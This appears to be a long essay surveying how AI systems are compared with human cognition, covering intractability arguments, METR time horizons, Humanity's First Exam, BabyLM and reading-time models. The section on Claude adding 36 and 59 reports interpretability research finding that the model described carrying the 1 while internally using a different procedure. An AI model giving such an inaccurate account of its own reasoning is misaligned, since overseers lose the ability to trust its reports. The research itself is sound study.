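Matching human behaviour can't prove that a machine uses the same procedure as people, but it can make this more probable. The less likely the match would be if the machine used some other procedure, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose that before any test we think there is a 10% chance that a machine does a task by the same procedure as people. If it does, its behaviour has a 90% chance of matching theirs, rather than 100%, because noisy data or a badly adapted test could hide the resemblance. If it uses a different procedure, the chance of a match is 60%. Of 1,000 such machines, 100 use the human procedure, and 90 of these match. Of the other 900, 540 also match. So 90 of the 630 matching machines use the human procedure, and a match raises the probability only from 10% to about 14%.

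If a different procedure matches only 5% of the time, 45 of the 900 match, and the probability rises to 90 out of 135, or 67%.

| Chance that a different procedure matches | Probability after a match | Probability after a failure to match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 5% | 67% | 1% |

A similar average score is usually weak evidence, because many procedures would produce it. The subtraction bugs were much stronger evidence, because few rival procedures would generate every wrong digit a child wrote on a whole test. When researchers train a system to reproduce human responses, as Binz's group did with Centaur, almost any flexible network might match people on experiments like those in its training. The 90% row then applies, and a good fit is almost no evidence about the system's procedure.

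A machine's failure to match human behaviour is often more informative than a match, but how informative it is also depends on the quality of the test. A test might suit machines so badly that even one using the human procedure would match people only 60% of the time. If machines using other procedures would match just as often, a failure gives no evidence about whether a machine uses the human procedure.

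Several weak tests can together provide strong evidence. Seven independent matches, each with a 60% chance of occurring if the machine used a different procedure from people, would raise the probability that it uses the same one from 10% to 65%. But the matches are seldom fully independent, as when several tests measure the same ability.

These percentages are invented, and nobody can count all the ways a machine might do a task. Guest and Martin think switching to probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty, because choosing the best explanation works only if there are good explanations to choose from. When Newell and colleagues defended the Logic Theorist in 1958, matching human behaviour by other means looked very unlikely because nobody had specified another practical mechanism. Researchers should therefore write down the rival mechanisms they can think of before the test, then choose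 conditions in which those rivals would behave differently. Shah and colleagues point out that a model can fit human data well overall and still fail on the contrast the experiment was designed to test.

The starting probability also needs a justification. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. If we know the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, we know it for all samples, but we can infer little about other waxes from the melting point of one piece, because waxes can have different ingredients. Two children who make the same subtraction mistakes have similar brains and similar schooling, so we can reasonably suspect the same bug. A language model has learned from what people wrote, but it doesn't have a human brain or a human childhood, so there is less reason to suspect that its mistakes have the same cause as a child's.

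More data would not necessarily settle the matter. Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij built a formal model of the psychologist's problem, which is to infer from a system's behaviour the processes that could have produced it. They proved that the problem remains intractable even with complete and error-free data, as Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science Further Problems for Mechanism* (2025) explains. This means that the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could finish the larger cases. Some versions cannot be solved by any program at all. The result concerns the problem in general, so it doesn't rule out success in particular cases such as school subtraction.

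### Is a human-like machine too hard to build?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They present a proof of this and conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a "decoy". If they are right, the starting probability in the calculation above is practically zero, and no realistic match could raise it much. They don't object to the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, and they want psychologists to use AI to state and test theories, as Newell did, without mistaking its products for minds.

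Their proof concerns an engineer who receives samples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that meets this standard in new situations:

P(response is human-like) ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible responses and |Bₛ| is the number that would be human-like in situation *s*. If 5 of 100 possible responses are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The program has to do better by a margin ε, which may shrink as the size of the problem, *n*, grows, though not too quickly. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program every time. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set a low standard because a proof that it is out of reach would also apply to any higher one.

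The proof shows that a fast method for the engineer's problem would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. That problem gives you samples, each a string of zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1, and asks which of two cases holds. Either a short program can predict the labels perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. Anyone with a fast, general method for learning from examples could run it on the samples. If it returned a program that did better than chance, the labels would be predictable, and if it failed, they probably would not be. So no such method exists unless the second problem is easier than computer scientists think.

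The proof relies on several assumptions. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) notes that arguments of this kind depend on widely believed but unproved statements such as P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. The theorem also applies only "without additional assumptions on the class of models", according to a summary in Neerlandistiek (2024), an online magazine for Dutch studies. Most importantly, the method must work for samples that follow any pattern a computer could efficiently generate.

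Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects to this last assumption because human behaviour does not follow an arbitrary pattern. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, obeys the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues showed that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s, but an engineer only needs a method that can learn the pattern in human behaviour. Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work equally well if "human-like cognition" were replaced with "recognising pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks have classified well since 2012.

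One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as any pattern. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and usually need paper for long procedures. Learning becomes easier if the record includes their written steps, and the problem may become unnatural if it leaves them out. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but this doesn't matter much to anyone trying to build a human-like machine.

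Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, though Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't show a human-like machine is possible. Centaur is also evidence against a practical reading of the theorem, because it learned from examples to predict what people do in laboratory tasks far better than chance, although those tasks are a tiny part of human life.

Van Rooij and Guest still hold their broader position, and their *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises AI researchers for confusing their products with theories of cognition, or even with minds. Guest and Martin's argument about correlation and mechanism supports this criticism without relying on the theorem or on any assumption about what engineers can build.

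### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers who can examine a model's internal workings do not have to infer its methods from its answers alone. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Children learn to add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1. The model instead used two paths at the same time. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

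When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do the sums without such guidance.

The model's correct answer and textbook explanation would have convincingly matched a schoolchild's, but both were compatible with a different procedure. The explanation was weak evidence because a model trained on human writing would probably give it whatever was happening inside. This also weakens the linking hypothesis that a model's written reasoning records its thinking. Internal evidence distinguishes the rival procedures much better, since a model that carried the 1 would need to represent it somewhere.

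To find the two paths, the researchers replaced parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret and traced which of them contributed to the answer. In this line of work they also suppress components in the original network to check that its behaviour changes as expected. The method is still limited, and Anthropic reported that it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study also describes a small model that answers without writing out steps. A model that writes out a long sum digit by digit may well carry, because it can use the digits it has already written.

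The researchers also did not compare the model with people doing mental arithmetic. Adults don't always use the school method, and someone in a hurry might well estimate the total and check the last digit. So the study shows that the model's procedure differed from the one it described, but leaves open whether some people add this way.

Addition is also a favourable case, because the school method specifies exactly what to look for. Psychologists' theories of memory or analogy are less definite, and Shah and colleagues note that the components of a network don't correspond neatly to ideas such as working memory. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models as cognitive science theories*, are more doubtful, and think that studies of a network's inner workings often focus on details too low-level to capture human thought.

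### What an unfamiliar mechanism can show

A machine can teach us something about people even if it works differently from them. According to some theories, no learner could learn a certain ability from a certain kind of experience without a particular innate structure. A single machine that learned the ability from that experience without the structure would refute that claim.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about grammar. Linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky have argued that the sentences children hear are too few and too ambiguous to teach them the rules of their language, so children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Language models have no such knowledge built in, yet Lampinen found that they could handle deeply nested sentences as well as people, or better. This is evidence that a learner can pick up nested grammar from text without innate grammatical rules, but not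 that children do so, because they may still have such rules. Shah and colleagues describe a match in a single model as at most a proof of possibility.

A network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim, made by Chomsky and others, that language models could learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on English and on altered forms of it. Some alterations shuffled the words, and others imposed rules that no known language has, such as placing a grammatical marker by counting words. The networks learned English more easily than the altered languages. Guerzhoy cites this work as an example of testing a concrete prediction from a sceptical theory. The result also partly answers Orr and colleagues, who argued that a network like Centaur could have learned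 almost any pattern.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can learn more by comparing networks that differ in only one respect. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues use this approach to ask why the mind has particular features. People find upside-down faces disproportionately hard to recognise, and psychologists long took this as a sign that face recognition is a special ability.

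In 2023, Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues reported that networks trained to tell individual faces apart had the same trouble with upside-down faces as people do. Networks trained to recognise objects did not, even when their training included as many faces and required them to detect faces. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars, and one trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones.

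The difference between the face and object networks must come from their training, since that is what the researchers varied. Extensive practice at telling similar things apart in one orientation, whether faces or cars, seems to be enough to produce the effect. People get that kind of practice with faces, which plausibly explains why they have trouble with upside-down ones. As in Anderson's rational analysis, this explanation is based on the problem to be solved, so it would remain plausible even if the brain and the network solved that problem by different steps.

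The same approach works for language. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child might hear by early adolescence. In the first round, many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from simple to complex, with little success. Changes to network design helped more. These findings are about training networks and don't necessarily apply to children, but they suggest that a network can learn a good deal of grammar without a graded sequence of lessons.

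BabyLM's word limit answers the objection that commercial models are poor evidence of learnability because they see far more text than any child. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times the BabyLM limit. A network trained on that much text can show that grammar is learnable from text, but not that the amount a child hears is enough, which is what the argument for innate grammar denies. On the challenge's tests, some of the best entries in the first BabyLM round outperformed models trained on trillions of words, so the quantity of text matters less than the objection assumes.

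Children also learn through their senses, as Shah and Varma note, and by interacting with other people, as Shah and colleagues add. A child who hears "cup" while reaching for one gets information that a text-only model lacks. A network that learns grammar without this help is a stronger counterexample for that reason, but a weaker one because it sees more text. The order of learning is also hard to interpret, because a network may master skills in the same order as children only because of the order in which its training text happened to arrive. Shah and colleagues would want to see whether changing that order has the effect a theory predicts.

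### When the process matters to an evaluator

Most people who evaluate AI systems want to know what the systems can do, and for that purpose it usually does not matter whether a system works the way a person does. Claude's answer of 95 is correct however the model arrived at it, and reliable results on two-digit sums are enough to show that a system can add two-digit numbers.

Knowing the procedure a model uses can replace some of the testing needed to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but only if the evaluator has the right procedure. A model can add 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately, because the estimate only has to be within about four of the true total. For two ten-digit numbers, an estimate that close would have to be accurate to about one part in a few billion, whereas carrying works for numbers of any length. An evaluator who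 had tested only two-digit sums and believed the model's claim that it carries would expect it to succeed on longer ones, and might be badly wrong.

Similarly, a system that passes the bar exam may lack skills that nearly every lawyer has. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some uses and far below human level in others.

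Shah and Varma argue that prediction matters more than explanation when researchers apply AI models to human thought, and that a model whose pattern of performance matches people's can be used to predict them. Each task on which the model succeeds adds confidence about the next, which is reasonable when the next task resembles the earlier ones. In 2026, writing with Alex Warstadt and Michael Frank, they put more weight on explanation and argued that behavioural fit alone is not enough to treat a model as an account of human thought.

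In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how language models do when the next task is different. They asked the models to reason about a research problem as a particular AI researcher would, and did this for 100 researchers whose papers people had annotated by hand. Another language model then rated from 1 to 5 how well the results matched the researcher's thinking in five respects, such as how the researcher framed problems and which methods they avoided.

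| What the model received | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the researcher | 3.09 | 3.52 |
| Another researcher's past work | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| The researcher's past work on other topics | 3.12 | 3.56 |
| The researcher's work on the same topic | 3.58 | 4.03 |

Averaged over the five ratings, the researcher's own past work was more useful than a stranger's, but on a new topic it raised the rating by only 0.04 points compared with no information. Work on the same topic added about half a point. The models seem to have gained much more from information about the topic than from anything constant in how the person thinks. Researchers may also carry their habits from topic to topic less than Gu and colleagues assume, or published introductions, which authors polish and reviewers influence, may hide those habits.

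## What use is human comparison once AI systems outperform people?

A human baseline is most useful when a system scores within the human range. Suppose the best of 300 people answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, while one AI system answers 92 and another 99. Both systems rank at the top of a percentile scale like the one in the DeepMind framework, although the first makes eight times as many mistakes as the second. If researchers recruited more people, they might find someone who scores 95, but percentiles can't separate two systems that both outperform everyone.

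Harder questions might distinguish the systems, but few people can answer them, and their time is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. Some questions have no known answer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer program could check the proof, so there was no need to compare it with a human answer. Answers to many other questions, such as which line of research to pursue, cannot be checked this way.

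### A scale measured in hours

People can still help to measure a system that outperforms them if researchers use them to measure the tasks. The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. These are five of the tasks:

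| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster |

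AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps, then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve:

P(success) = logistic(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the typical time taken by the people who succeeded, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 would have a 77% chance on a half-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. Its chance would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. The study found similar gaps, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

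According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete.

The formula resembles item response theory, but it bases task difficulty on how long people take instead of on the agents' results, so adding an agent doesn't change the others' scores. Like ADeLe's scales, the time horizon can extend beyond what any individual can do. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

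### Why the measurements are getting harder

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

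A fitted curve gives a precise time horizon only if the agent fails a fair number of tasks, and the best agents were failing too few. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that after Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, the margin of error on its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

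Longer tasks are also harder for the people whose completion times are used. In the original study, fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded on many of the longer tasks, and Kwa and colleagues used only the successful ones. They also calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for the professionals, who could spend up to eight hours on a task. This is shorter than o3's 110 minutes, but it is probably an underestimate, because the way the professionals were paid encouraged them to give up early and move on to a task they could finish.

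The human times are therefore uncertain, and ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all the human times by the same factor also stretches every horizon by the same factor. However, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the error would grow with task length and could distort the trend. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

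The other difficulty is scoring. Programs can score many software tasks automatically, and developers can also train models on tasks that can be checked this way, so models improve fastest on these tasks. METR's November update therefore included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the first test, people judged the models' work instead of competing with them. This works only while the judges can tell good work from bad, which becomes harder as the work approaches or passes their own level.

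### Does human time measure difficulty for a machine?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus argues that human time is a flawed measure of difficulty. A task can take a person hours because it involves a lot of typing, which isn't hard for a machine. Another can take seconds because people have good eyesight or already know the background.

On average, human time predicts machine success. Across METR's original tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' success rates. But those tasks ranged from seconds to many hours, and human time may be of little use for comparing two tasks that both take two hours. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,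 and had mixed results on the rest, so its 50% chance mostly reflected a mixture of tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't.

The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. Kwa and colleagues took a few real problems from METR's own software and gave them to the staff who maintained it and to outside professionals. The outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates were consistent with the outsiders' times but lower than the staff's times would predict. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took the staff less than five minutes and an outsider 93 minutes. Models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of people is small and biased, and that its tasks are unrealistic.

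Data from real work show the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate also varied by kind of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures suggest a 50% horizon of only two or three hours, far below METR's 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. But METR times outsiders, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who know the project. If outsiders generally take 5 to 18 times as long, 27 hours of an outsider's work is 1.5 to 5.4 hours of an insider's, which is consistent with OpenAI's results. That ratio comes from only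 four problems, so this explanation is uncertain, and OpenAI's tasks are also messier than METR's.

METR also looked at other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and found similar growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon of 27 hours for software doesn't imply a similar horizon for law.

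Even within software, each additional hour of time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that AI scores can show which of two systems is better but not how much better. Going from a one-hour horizon to two hours might take a small improvement, and going from 10 hours to 20 a large one, or the reverse. Time horizons are good evidence that newer models can do longer tasks, but much weaker evidence that ability doubles every few months.

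### Humanity's First Exam

AI systems that can complete a day's programming can still fail at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the technical report on Google's benchmark of 544 elementary questions, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens. One question shows a picture of mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

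The questions come in 136 families, each made up of four closely related versions. Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models without tools and scored the answers in several ways. The results for the top five models were:

| Score | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | One question right on one try | 96% to 98% |
| Lenient family score | Success with up to four tries | 100% |
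| Strict family score | All four versions right on all four tries | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The strict score requires 16 correct answers in a row. If a model got 97% of single answers right and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only 61% of the families. The top models passed 86%, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families. With 3% of all answers wrong and 14% of families failed, a model gets about one in five answers wrong in the families it fails. Someone who asked one of these questions once would usually get the right answer and have no reason to suspect a problem. Weaker models did far worse on the strict score, with the lowest at 18.6%, although they too solved nearly every family when they could retry.

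Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols, probably because reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the image.

A strict score of 85.8% doesn't show that the models are less reliable than people. A person who gets 99% of such questions right and slips at random would also pass only 85% of the question families. People slip more often than test designers expect, as the nine people who tried SimpleBench did. A fair comparison would have people answer all the versions repeatedly and score them by the same strict rule.

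The score is also a poor guide to how often models fail on everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept the original question in each family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. These known weak spots are changing. Google reports significant progress on the benchmark over the past six months and has invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

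### Where trust by analogy fails

Human comparison can also identify failures that people wouldn't expect, as it does in Humanity's First Exam. Reviewers accepted a question only if it was easy to explain, ordinary people could easily solve it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure would seem absurd given its other abilities. The last condition depends on what we expect of other people. We assume that anyone who can write a complicated program can also count mugs, so we wouldn't think to check.

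As with the bar exam, this assumption is much safer for people than for machines. A company might let an AI assistant read its invoices because the assistant does well on difficult accounting questions, and never discover that it sometimes misreads a column in a scanned page.

To find such cases, researchers can ask people how hard they think each question is and compare their answers with the model's mistakes. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, which does this for arithmetic, word puzzles, geography, science and handling information. ReliabilityBench draws on 189 residents of the United States and the United Kingdom and 401 questions, each in 27 wordings. Lexin Zhou's group, which later developed ADeLe, used this method in 2024. They found that larger and more heavily post-trained models still failed some questions that people considered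 easy while solving much harder ones, so users could not safely skip checking the answers at any level of difficulty.

### Better at predicting words, worse at predicting readers

A system that outperforms people at a task can be a worse model of how people do it. For example, a language model's surprisal at a word, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability, helps to predict how long people take to read it. In 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared models from several families and found that, within a family, larger models predicted text better but fitted people's reading times worse. In particular, the larger models underestimated how long people spend on names.

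For example, a passage might describe a little-known nineteenth-century chemist and then give the chemist's surname. A reader who has never heard of the chemist might give the surname a probability of one in 1,024, or 10 bits of surprisal. A large model trained on the chemist's biography might give it one half, or 1 bit. The model predicts the surname better than the reader does, but its low surprisal leads to the wrong prediction that the reader will hardly slow down.

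Oh and Tal Linzen have since argued that language models have become "superhuman" at prediction mainly because they remember far more facts and passages from their training than any reader could, and because they have almost perfect access to the earlier words of a text. Oh and Linzen want researchers to build models with more human-like memory, but they think the existing data on human reading are not good enough to measure progress towards this.
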